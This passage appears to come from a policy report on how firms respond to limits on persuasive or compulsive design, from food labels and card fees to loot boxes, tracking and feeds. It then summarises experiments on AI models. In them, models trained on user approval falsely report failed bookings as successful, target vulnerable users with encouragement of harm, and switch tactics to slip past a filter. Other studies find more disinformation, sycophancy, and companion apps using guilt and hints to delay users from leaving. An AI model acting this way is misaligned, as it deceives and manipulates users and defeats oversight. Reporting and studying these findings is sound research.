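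In Chile, the households that cared most about price also reacted most strongly to the labels. They moved to unlabelled cereals, whose makers had to compete for these households on price. This competition made the law more effective by giving poorer households another reason to choose healthier cereal. With a different mix of buyers, price changes could have weakened the law's effect.

The labels had the most effect when they told people something new. Barahona and colleagues found that shoppers mainly abandoned foods they had wrongly believed to be healthy. Another study, cited by Pachali and colleagues, found strong effects on cereal but none on chocolate or cookies, and most people already know that chocolate contains sugar. By the same reasoning, a warning about sycophancy should matter more for an assistant that people assume is neutral than for a companion chatbot that openly offers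 affection.

The clustering below the thresholds suggests that setting a maximum score on a sycophancy test may lead providers to improve only enough to pass. Even so, the Chilean law gave manufacturers a reward that they could earn only by changing the product, which the broadcast cigarette ban did not do.

### Capped fees on credit cards

A rule can also limit how firms collect money from customers they already have. The American CARD Act of 2009 restricted late fees on consumer credit cards and required a customer's consent before a bank could charge for going over the credit limit. Banks warned that they would have to raise interest rates or lend less to make up for the lost fees.

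Agarwal and colleagues (2015) tested this with data on 160 million accounts, comparing consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law didn't cover. The limits reduced the yearly cost of borrowing by 1.6% of the average balance, or $32 for someone who owed $2,000. For people with low credit scores, the saving was more than 5%. They found no evidence that banks raised interest to make up for it or reduced lending, and they estimated the total saving at $11.9 billion a year.

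The law restricted interest increases on existing debts, but banks could still have recovered the money by charging more on new cards. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that customers gave the fees little attention and that competition between banks was weak. If so, the fees had mostly added to banks' profits rather than funding lower interest rates. In a fiercely competitive market, banks would have spent the fee income on benefits to attract customers, and a cap would have forced them to withdraw some of those benefits.

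In Huang and Xiao's simulated car-rental markets, by contrast, sellers recovered much of their lost fee revenue. The credit card study is much stronger evidence, because it observed actual firms and had a comparison group. Its result would apply best to an AI provider that earned money from something users hardly noticed, such as undisclosed payments for recommendations, and less well to free plans that visibly depend on advertising.

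### Why the results differed

The table compares the markets where there is evidence, observed or simulated, on how sellers competed afterward.

| Restriction | Did it remove useful information? | What buyers could judge | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglass advertising | Yes | Price, but only after searching | Higher prices |
| Crisp advertising (simulated) | Probably little | Taste and price | Lower prices |
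| Chilean food labels | No, it added some | Healthiness, once labelled | Some new recipes, mixed price changes |
| Credit card fees | No | Interest more easily than fees | Lower total cost to customers |

Eyeglass advertising helped people find cheaper sellers, so banning it raised prices. Crisp advertising made people care less about price, so banning it lowered prices. A regulator who knows only that a rule would reduce advertising can't predict whether prices will rise or fall.

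A limit on one practice leads a firm to substitute another only if it changes what the alternatives are worth to the firm. Banks could have raised interest on new cards, but if that had been profitable, they would probably have done it before the law. In the crisp simulation, the ban made shoppers more sensitive to price, so a price cut became worthwhile. In Chile, the label helped people notice a healthier recipe they would otherwise have missed.

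Limiting only notifications would not make an AI assistant's accuracy easier to judge. Published test scores could, much as Chile's food labels made it easier for shoppers to judge how healthy a product was.

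## Limits on compulsive design and tracking in games, apps and websites

Games, apps and websites resemble AI assistants more closely than cigarettes or crisps do, because the persuasion is part of the product and the company can change it with a software update. Governments have limited playing time, paid random rewards, tracking and social media feeds, and Apple has limited tracking by apps on iPhones. Researchers have mostly measured whether the restricted practice declined, and only occasionally what companies did next, so there is better evidence on whether the limits were evaded than on where companies redirected their efforts.

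### Playing time in China and South Korea

In November 2019 China ordered online game companies to limit players under 18 to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and to block them from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. Players also had to register and log in under their real names, according to *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*. In September 2021 the government cut the allowance to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

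In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) tested the 2019 rule with telemetry, the usage records that software sends back automatically. Unity Technologies, whose software many developers use to build games, supplied records of seven billion hours of play by 2.4 billion player profiles. The records covered the eleven weeks before the rule and the eleven after. The team counted a week as heavy if someone played for more than four hours on each of six days.

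The share of heavy players rose from 0.77% before the rule to 0.88% after it. The odds of heavy play were 1.14 times as high, well short of the doubling that the team had chosen in advance as the smallest change that would matter. Heavy play rose even more in Belgium and Sweden over the same weeks, so the rule probably didn't cause the increase. The 2021 cut didn't reduce heavy play in these records either.

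The main weakness is that the records contain no ages. Tencent, China's largest game company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If they had also been 6.4% of the heavy players in Unity's data, and the rule had stopped every one of them, the share of heavy players would have fallen from 0.77% to about 0.72%, a smaller change than the rise that occurred. The rule's effect could therefore have gone unnoticed even if every child had obeyed it. Tencent's figure dates from after the rule, so minors may have made up more of the total before it. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge the missing ages but still think an ineffective policy is the most plausible explanation. The data support only the conclusion that heavy play didn't visibly fall in this part of the market.

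Children gave a very different account. *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,715 young people with an average age of about eleven. Based on their answers, 93.6% complied with the 2021 rule, and average gaming time fell from 60 to 44 minutes a day. Children have an obvious reason to say they obey the law, and the minutes may include offline games, which the rule didn't cover.

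Both results could be right. Tencent says it enforced the limits, while Unity's data come mainly from small developers, which may not have had the means to check ages. Children could have played less overall while some heavy players moved to games that ignored the rule. Children could also have borrowed an adult's account. Zendle and colleagues consider both explanations but can't test them. They found no sign of children opening extra accounts, since new installations fell from 127 million to 119 million a week after the rule.

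From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred online game companies from serving children under 16 between midnight and early morning. Zendle and colleagues cite an analysis of self-reported playing time that suggested the law didn't reduce play. The law largely exempted mobile games, which became far more popular while it was in force, so children could still play on a phone at night.

Neither country's time limit gave companies much reason to make their games less gripping, which is what the attention models predict for a limit on total time.

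### Belgium's ban on loot boxes

A loot box is a bundle of virtual items that a player pays for without knowing what is inside. In 2018 Belgium's gambling regulator declared that paid loot boxes broke existing gambling law and threatened to prosecute companies that sold them without a license. Companies could change their games, leave the market, or carry on, according to *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their “ban”*, published by Peer Community in Registered Reports.

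Leon Xiao's *Breaking Ban* (2023) examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium in 2022, four years after the country announced its ban on loot boxes, and found that 82 still sold random rewards. Among games rated suitable for players aged 12 and over, the share was about 80%, according to 80 Level's *Study Shows Belgium's Loot Boxes Ban Proved Ineffective*. *The Belgian ‘ban’ on loot boxes did NOT work* (Xiao, 2023) reports that Belgium's justice minister accepted this independent count.

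The count can't show how many of these games would have had loot boxes without the ban. As a rough comparison, about 70% of top-grossing games on Google Play in Britain, which had no ban, contained them in November 2024. The store and year differ, but nothing suggests that loot boxes had become rare in Belgium.

Some large companies did comply. Nintendo, EA, Valve and Psyonix stopped selling loot boxes in Belgium, and Activision Blizzard kept one game out of the country, according to MCV's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study*. This put them in the position of the firm in the worked prisoner's dilemma that holds back while its rival persuades. Xiao warned that games from companies that ignored the ban could replace those that law-abiding companies had withdrawn. Nobody has measured how much revenue moved this way, but a ban without enforcement clearly gives firms an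 incentive to ignore it, because it costs the most to those that obey.

Companies hid little of this. One researcher could find the loot boxes by playing the games, but the regulator lacked the money to act against so many companies. A limit on AI assistants could also fail for lack of enforcement money, even if outsiders could easily detect violations.

The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, wants a wider ban. Its Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law proposed in November 2026, would outlaw paid loot boxes for anyone under 18 and let adults turn them off (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The Commission could investigate widespread violations itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Enforcement would then depend less on the budget of a small national regulator.

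### Apple's tracking prompt

Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask users for permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. If a user refuses, the phone withholds the identifier that advertisers had used to recognize it. Because Apple controls the operating system, it can enforce this part of the rule without going to court.

Other ways of recognizing a phone were harder to block. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of 1,759 apps from before and after the change. Apple's rule stopped apps from collecting the identifier without permission, but the average number of tracking tools built into each app stayed about the same. Many apps still collected details that could identify a device when combined, a method called fingerprinting. The study found nine apps that broke Apple's rules by obtaining a shared, fingerprint-based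 identifier from a server. This tracking was concealed, since neither the permission prompt nor the apps' screens would have revealed it.

Apps also moved somewhat from advertising toward charging users, according to *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization* (Kesler, 2022). This is neither clearly redirection nor clearly substitution. The developer of a paid app has less reason to track people, but users lose a free service, and the study didn't measure whether the apps improved.

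The best-known estimate of lost revenue comes from Meta, whose finance chief told investors in February 2022 that Apple's changes would cost the company about $10 billion that year. The estimate may be too high, because Meta had been campaigning against the prompt and had weak results to explain. Meta's revenue grew by 16% in 2023, after it rebuilt much of its advertising system to work with less data from other companies' apps.

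A rule that one company imposes on others also raises a competition problem. Apple sells advertising too, and it treated its own use of customers' data differently from tracking by outside firms. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it introduced the prompt. The authority said Apple's approach was particularly hard on smaller publishers. An app store or phone maker that limited engagement tactics in AI assistants could have the same conflict of interest if it offered its own assistant.

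### Consent banners

European law generally requires websites to get consent before using cookies to track visitors. But the websites design the consent request themselves, and they earn more when visitors agree.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined the consent banners on 680 popular British websites that used the five leading suppliers of consent software. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three requirements the study checked: visitors had to consent by a clear action, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no optional box could be ticked in advance. In an experiment with 40 people, moving the refusal button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

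A cookie banner that looks lawful can still misreport a visitor's choice. Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, recorded what 1,426 European websites stored after a visit. They found that 141 sites registered consent before the visitor had chosen anything, and 27 registered it after the visitor had refused. An audit of a banner's design only has to examine the banner, but this audit had to compare the visitor's choice with the signal sent to advertisers.

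Both audits date from 2020, and enforcement has changed some banners since then. In January 2022 France's privacy regulator fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. Google added a button to reject all cookies that spring. Regulators could probably get similar results with AI assistants when the violation is as visible as a missing button. But if a law let providers use persuasive features with the user's consent, providers might put most of their effort into how they word the request for consent.

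### Social media feeds in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On February 6, 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke this law. The features at issue include infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalized recommendations (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

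TikTok already offered tools for limiting screen time, but the Commission thought they were too easy to dismiss. It also criticized the company for ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and change its recommendations. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

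A further preliminary finding, on November 6, dealt more directly with what TikTok optimizes for. Regulators want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time to choose videos and to give more weight to users' explicit preferences (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). Officials told reporters that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). TikTok rejected this finding too. Neither finding is final, so there is no result to measure yet.

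Removing viewing time as a signal for the feed may change little if likes and comments can serve as proxies for it, as hearts did for retention at Meta. The Commission complained that the feed shows more of the same whenever someone scrolls or likes a video.

The evidence on single features is better. *Addictive Platform Features and Digital Addiction* (Harpenau, Taş and Wiewiorra, 2025) describes an experiment in which turning off autoplay on Netflix shortened viewing sessions. In another, people who switched to a less personalized TikTok feed opened the app less often and spent less time on it, but also enjoyed it less. That loss of enjoyment is one reason a platform might not want to make the change before its rivals do.

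The Digital Fairness Act would require companies to let adults switch off any feature that is designed to encourage compulsive use or is likely to do so. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that this leaves too much of the work to users. Harpenau and colleagues' survey of 3,252 people in Germany supports the objection. Most respondents noticed no effect of such features on their use and saw no need to regulate themselves. Those who are wrong about this are unlikely to look for the switch, but turning the features off by default would reach them along with everyone else.

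### American laws on addictive feeds

New York and California each passed a law in 2024 that restricts "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. The laws define such a feed mainly as one that selects or ranks posts using information about the user or their device. Platforms can still show minors the posts from accounts they follow in date order. Both laws also restrict notifications at night.

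New York's restrictions take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules, and she published a draft in September 2025. The same month, a federal appeals court left most of California's law in place after a challenge by NetChoice, a technology industry group, but blocked a requirement to hide like counts on posts by default. The judges treated that requirement as a limit on speech, and an American rule about what an AI assistant may say to its users could face the same objection.

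A rule that defines a feed by its use of personal data is harder to evade than a ban on infinite scroll. But it also covers personalization that helps people, and it misses feeds that keep people watching by showing everyone the same popular videos.

### Why a ban on one feature invites redesign

A law that banned infinite scroll would not change how a company chooses the feature that replaces it. A video app could stop after every twenty clips and show a large button for twenty more, with the opening seconds of the next clip playing behind it. Its engineers could A/B test ten such designs and keep the one that recovered the most viewing time.

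Companies have many alternative designs for prolonging use. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2024) posed as teenagers on 17 large platforms and catalogued 63 such designs in *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms*. They grouped the designs into four strategies: enticing people into a session, pressuring them into one, lulling them into continuing, and making it hard to stop. They argue that these strategies will outlast any particular design and are therefore a more stable target for regulation.

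Broader rules are harder to apply, though. *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (Yi and Li, 2024), a review of 65 studies of manipulative interfaces, found that regulators struggle to say which designs are wrong and to identify a harm they can act on. A company can tell whether its app has infinite scroll, but it may disagree in good faith that the app "lulls" anyone.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would combine the two approaches, with a general ban on manipulative interfaces and a list of forbidden designs that the Commission could extend without a new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that the Act would also prohibit conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with its digital rules. This should shorten the time between a redesign and a response, if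 someone notices the redesign. The European Parliament and the member states must still approve the proposal.

### Rules that cover only some companies

When a rule binds only the largest firms, users can get the restricted feature elsewhere. Chinese players may have moved to small developers' games, and South Korea's exemption for mobile games let children switch to those games without leaving home. The rule would then look successful in the covered firms' figures, even if total use had hardly changed.

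Covering all companies creates a different problem, because regulators can't inspect them all and compliance costs weigh more heavily on a newcomer than on TikTok. Unity's data included more than a million games, plausibly from tens of thousands of companies, many of them too small to run reliable age checks. The Digital Fairness Act would apply to every business with an online interface that sells to EU consumers.

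A few companies develop the leading AI models, but many small firms build companion chatbots on top of them. A rule that covers only the largest assistants could push their most attached users to these smaller apps, which may have no oversight. Regulators could reach some of the smaller apps by making model developers responsible for how their business customers use the models, much as Apple sets rules for app developers through its App Store.

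### Who measured the outcomes

| Outcome | Who collected the data | Who analyzed it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy play in China | Unity | Independent researchers |
| Children's gaming time in China | Independent researchers, by survey | Independent researchers |
| Minors' share of play on Tencent's games | Tencent | Tencent |
| Loot boxes on sale in Belgium | Xiao | Xiao |
| Tracking tools in iPhone apps | Independent researchers | Independent researchers |
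| Meta's lost revenue | Meta | Meta |
| Valid consent on websites | Independent researchers | Independent researchers |

Outsiders could count loot boxes and inspect banners without permission, but they needed a company's help to learn how long people played, and even then they didn't get the players' ages. The Commission had to demand internal documents from TikTok for its investigation. None of these measurements tracked the quality of the games, apps or websites before and after a rule took effect, so none could detect the form of redirection that matters most for AI assistants.

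## Experiments on AI models trained to persuade and on how users respond

Researchers can train one copy of an AI model to win people over, leave another copy unchanged, and compare the two, which was seldom possible with games or websites. Such experiments show how competition for approval changes a model's answers and whether users reward the change. Most last an hour or less, so they reveal less about which users stop using a model months later.

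### Models that compete for customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win contests for customers, voters and social media readers. The title alludes to an essay about races that leave every competitor worse off. Each contest worked as follows:

1. The model read a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article. It then wrote two versions of a sales pitch, a campaign statement or a social media post, with instructions to stay truthful.
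2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini but each with a different life story, read both versions, wrote down their thoughts and picked one.
3. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model trained on the version that most of them picked. In *text feedback*, it also trained to predict their thoughts.
4. The trained model competed against its untrained original on new products, candidates and articles. GPT-4o then checked both models' messages for deception and other harms.

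El and Zou did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their headline results were these:

| Contest | Gain over the untrained model | Reported harm | Share of messages with that harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing up 14.0% | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Elections | 4.9% | Disinformation up 22.3% | 5.70% to 6.97% |
| Social media | 7.5% | Disinformation up 188.6% | 1.66% to 4.79% |

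A 6.3% gain in sales means the trained model won 56.3% of its contests, where 50% would be a tie. The percentages for harm are relative increases, and the harms stayed rare.

Two of the three pairs also combine different training runs. In sales, the 6.3% comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning and the 14.0% from Llama after text feedback. In elections, the vote gain comes from Llama and the increase in disinformation from Qwen, whose own vote gain in that run was only 2.4%. The social media figures both come from a single model, Qwen after text feedback.

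The evidence for deceptive marketing is weak. GPT-4o checked the sales pitches three times, and in two of those rounds the trained and untrained versions of Llama had the same rate of deception, 2.54%. The evidence that training increased Qwen's social media disinformation is much stronger, because the increase was nearly the same size in every round. One of the trained model's posts, for example, raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. But Llama, trained in the same way on the same task, gained readers while its disinformation fell by 29%. The most consistent change was in populist rhetoric, which increased with both models and both training methods.

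Competition for an audience can make a model less honest, but it doesn't always. The effect seems to depend on what the audience likes. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, education and income instead of by life story, the trained models still won more contests, but the average change in election disinformation fell to zero.

The simulated buyers also saw only the two pitches, so they couldn't check the claims. One pitch, for example, included the claim that a watch case was made of silicone, which wasn't in the product description. A real buyer who discovered that such a claim was false might return the product and avoid the seller. El and Zou acknowledge that real people may penalize fabrication in ways their simulation leaves out. They also showed human participants pairs of Llama's sales pitches, and the participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925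 cases (56.2%). This closely matches the simulation, but the participants also judged only the text and didn't buy anything.

Everyone in the simulation also had to choose one of the two messages, so all the gains were business stealing by design, and the experiment couldn't have found an increase in total sales or reading. When a model trained by one method competed against the same model trained by the other, they split the audience almost evenly, with an average edge of 0.2 percentage points in sales, 1.2 in elections and 1.6 on social media. The two models' efforts largely canceled out, but the audience still received the messages that training had changed.

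### Models trained on users' approval

An assistant talks to one person at a time, so it can learn to treat people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

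In another setting, users confided in the model as they might in a therapist, and some wanted approval for drug use or violence. Even when only 2% of users rewarded that approval, the model learned to recognize them from details of their character and encourage the behavior, while giving everyone else ordinary advice. A company that looked at average satisfaction, or read a few hundred random conversations, could easily miss this.

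Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the behavior by using another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but became more likely to steer users away from booking at all, which the filter was worse at catching. This resembled substitution inside a single model. The new tactic emerged without anyone designing it, because it still earned high ratings.

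These experiments used simulated users, whose instructions led them to reward harmful answers. They show what training can do when some people's approval is a poor guide to whether an answer is good, but they don't measure how often that happens. Meta's training on real users' heart emojis had much milder effects, though it also kept large fixed rewards for helpfulness and safety.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after talking with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them of it. The control group had no such conversation.

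The team used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far each reply would move a person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model produced at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and the share of inaccurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. A provider could use the same method to choose replies that lead to a purchase or a renewed subscription.

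Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence made it more persuasive than telling it to use stories or moral appeals, but it also made some models less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under this instruction and 78% under the others. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the two versions differed only in OpenAI's post-training. A company can therefore change how persuasive its assistant is through a general update, which a rule limited to deliberate training for persuasion would not cover.

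The models' persuasiveness may not come from their false claims. When the team told a Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. If the result holds, providers would lose little persuasive power under an accuracy rule, so they might accept it readily and keep persuading users with true but one-sided facts.

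Personalization added only about 0.4 points on average, so a ban on using personal data would have done little to weaken these political arguments. Such a ban could matter more for an assistant that someone has used for a year.

Hackenburg and colleagues also contacted some participants a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. Persuasion by an assistant can therefore last, but more than half of the effect measured at the end of a conversation may fade within a month.

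### Whether users reward flattery

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that flattery attracts users. In one of its experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. One version of the chatbot treated the person's actions as justified and the other as unjustified.

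People who talked to the approving version were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. They still rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and gave a 13% higher rating for how likely they were to use it again for similar questions. An experiment with imagined conflicts found the same increases in rated quality and likelihood of using it again.

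The 13% is a difference in people's stated intention to return, about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, and nobody checked whether they did. The comparison is also extreme, because the other chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore shows that people prefer an assistant that takes their side to one that condemns them, but without a neutral chatbot it can't show how many users a provider would lose by making its assistant merely balanced.

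The version of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added an experiment in which 801 people read the same kinds of replies. Some believed a person had written them, and others knew they came from an AI. The label did not significantly change how much the flattery affected their judgment, so a notice that the adviser is a machine may offer little protection. Flattery had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective.

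That last result may matter for sponsored recommendations. Buyers expect a sales pitch like the ones in El and Zou's contests to be one-sided, but someone who asks an assistant which oven to buy probably expects neutral advice. That expectation could make a paid recommendation more persuasive than an ordinary advertisement. Neither experiment tested this directly.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports less alarming results, partly because it tested a different question. It compared an ordinary chatbot, which was already somewhat sycophantic, with a more sycophantic one and with no chatbot. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each faced ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported that leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

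The ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with people who decided alone. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82% had expected the opposite. The chatbot's flattery did not simply push people further in the direction they already favored, probably because even a biased adviser supplied useful facts and some objections. With the more sycophantic chatbot, people's choices were about as far apart as they would have been without advice.

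Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, though this difference could be due to chance. The experimenters gave a small random group the chatbot they chose, so participants had a reason to answer honestly.

The choice of underlying model mattered more. Participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to keep the chatbot when it ran on GPT-5.2 than on the older GPT-4o. In this setting, a provider that moved effort from flattery to building a better model would have gained users. This is some of the most direct evidence that redirecting effort in this way could benefit providers. However, the two models also differ in tone and style, so ability may not explain the whole gap.

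The results from Cheng and colleagues and from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* are compatible, because people may strongly prefer mild approval to condemnation yet gain nothing from more praise. Neither experiment measured what a provider would lose by reducing sycophancy to a neutral level.

The types of question also differed. A participant dividing a small sum of money has less pride at stake than someone describing a quarrel with a sister. Flattery may be more attractive to the person describing the quarrel, who also has no correct answer to check it against.

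*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also put its opening questions to 102 other models from 17 companies. All the models favored the user's leaning, but sycophancy had not increased since 2024, so the results showed no sign that competition was making it worse. However, the models answered under the experiment's own instructions, and most consumer apps built on them add instructions and memory that could change the result.

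### Keeping users who are trying to leave

The effect of flattery on use is hard to isolate because flattery is spread through a whole conversation. Goodbyes are easier to study because the user has just said they want to stop. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 200 scripted farewells to each of six popular companion apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used guilt, pressure or another tactic to delay the user's exit. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, used no such tactics.

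To test whether these replies worked, the team had 1,161 people talk with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one goodbye and the reply from a fictional app, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

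| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time, in seconds | Intention to leave the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user by the arm | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 | 70 |

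All five tactics increased use. De Freitas and colleagues report up to 14 times more engagement, but the baseline was almost zero. The most effective reply, the hint, kept people 82 seconds longer than the neutral reply, which adds about 9% to a 15-minute conversation.

People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The hint made them curious, while the other replies made some people angry enough to answer back. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the team read, the user repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one offered to talk again after eight that evening. Others called the chatbot creepy or asked whether it was threatening them.

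All of these messages would count as use in a company's engagement figures. Meta picked training examples using a prediction of whether the user would send another message. Such a prediction doesn't show whether the user is interested or annoyed, so training on it could reward a reply that starts an argument.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so the tactic did not depend on a long relationship. A rule that protected only long-term or heavy users would therefore leave new users unprotected.

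The tactics differed much more in how much they harmed the company than in how much they benefited it. Begging and pretended force made people far more inclined to abandon the app, warn others about it and think that the company deserved a lawsuit. The hint had no significant effect on any of these. Providers therefore already have a commercial reason to drop the most obviously coercive lines, but users' reactions do little to discourage the hint, which works best. A regulator who relied on complaints would probably ban begging without noticing the more effective tactic.

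The hint may have downsides that the experiment missed. Participants rated a single message in an imagined app, so the experiment couldn't show whether users would eventually lose patience if they stayed for "one more thing" every night and never heard anything worth staying for. The neutral reply was also rather curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have made the alternatives look better.

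### Users who notice flattery and users who want warmth

Some users detect flattery, in some cases by comparing ChatGPT's answers with those of rival assistants. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT, written in the second half of 2025. Users described asking Claude or Gemini the same question and getting criticism where ChatGPT had offered praise. A start-up founder proposed deliberately weak business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and it approved of them. Others reworded a question and got the opposite answer, or posed as a different person to test the assistant.

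These users responded by changing their instructions, for example by asking the assistant to take on a more critical persona. Multi-homing makes such checks easy and may discipline providers, an effect that the single-platform models of attention leave out. But the researchers found the posts by searching for words related to flattery on a forum for people interested enough in ChatGPT to discuss it, so the posts show how users can detect flattery but can't be used to estimate how many do. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one.

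Some users recognize the affirmation and want it anyway. Noshin and colleagues found that some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation sought out approving answers and described them as a source of support. Other posters worried that these people were the most likely to become dependent. Such answers could support a person at one time and lead to dependence at another.

Experiments also suggest that a companion's warmth can help. Earlier work by De Freitas and colleagues found that talking with AI companions can relieve loneliness because people feel heard. That research included 314 people who talked with a companion for 15 minutes a day over a week. A week is long enough to show that the benefit goes beyond the pleasure of a first conversation, but too short to show whether people later see less of their friends.

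Warmth and sycophancy are also partly separable. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, whether a reply approved of what people had done affected how far they believed they were in the right and whether they wanted to apologize, but making the reply friendlier did not. Flourish likewise offers emotional support without delaying people's goodbyes. A limit could therefore target false approval and attempts to keep users from leaving while still allowing a friendly tone, so the lonely users who benefit from that tone would not lose it.

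### What the extra use replaces

How a limit would affect competition depends on whether persuasion takes users from rivals, creates new use, or drives users away later. The experimental results differ by tactic.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* offers the clearest evidence on competition between providers, because keeping one chatbot meant giving up another. Extra flattery won no users in that experiment. If the same holds outside it, adding flattery would be a poor way to take users from rivals, and providers could forgo it without waiting for a joint limit. The stated intentions in Cheng and colleagues' experiments don't settle whether flattery draws users from rivals. Someone who plans to bring the next quarrel to an approving chatbot might otherwise have asked a rival assistant, a friend, or nobody.

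Goodbye tactics add a modest amount of time on the app. De Freitas and colleagues found explicit farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations, depending on the chatbot. If the hint added 82 seconds to each of those conversations, the average across all conversations would rise by 9 to 19 seconds, or 1% to 2% of a 15-minute conversation. The tactic would reduce total use if it drove away people who accounted for more than about 2% of it. This calculation is rough, since the effect could grow with habit or fade with familiarity.

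A loss of that size seems quite possible for the begging and the pretended force, given how strongly people said they would want to leave. It seems less likely for the hint. The extra minute and a half that the hint adds also probably comes from whatever the user was about to do next, which late in the evening is more often sleeping than using a rival chatbot. If so, banning the hint would protect users' time but do little to reduce wasteful competition between providers, and each provider would lose some use that it had not taken from competitors.

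Longer experiments could give people either a persuasive or a plain version of an assistant for several months and record their use of every assistant they have. This would show what share of any extra use of the persuasive version came from rivals. The smaller that share, the more use every provider would lose under a joint limit on persuasion, and the stronger their reason to look for another tactic to regain it.

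## What AI assistant companies have done in the market

OpenAI has released a flattering model and withdrawn it, replaced another model with one that had a less warm tone, and added advertising to ChatGPT. Companion app companies have built payment systems around users' attachment. These cases show what managers do when usage figures conflict with other goals. They are weaker evidence of how users respond, because models, prices and features kept changing at the same time.

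### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

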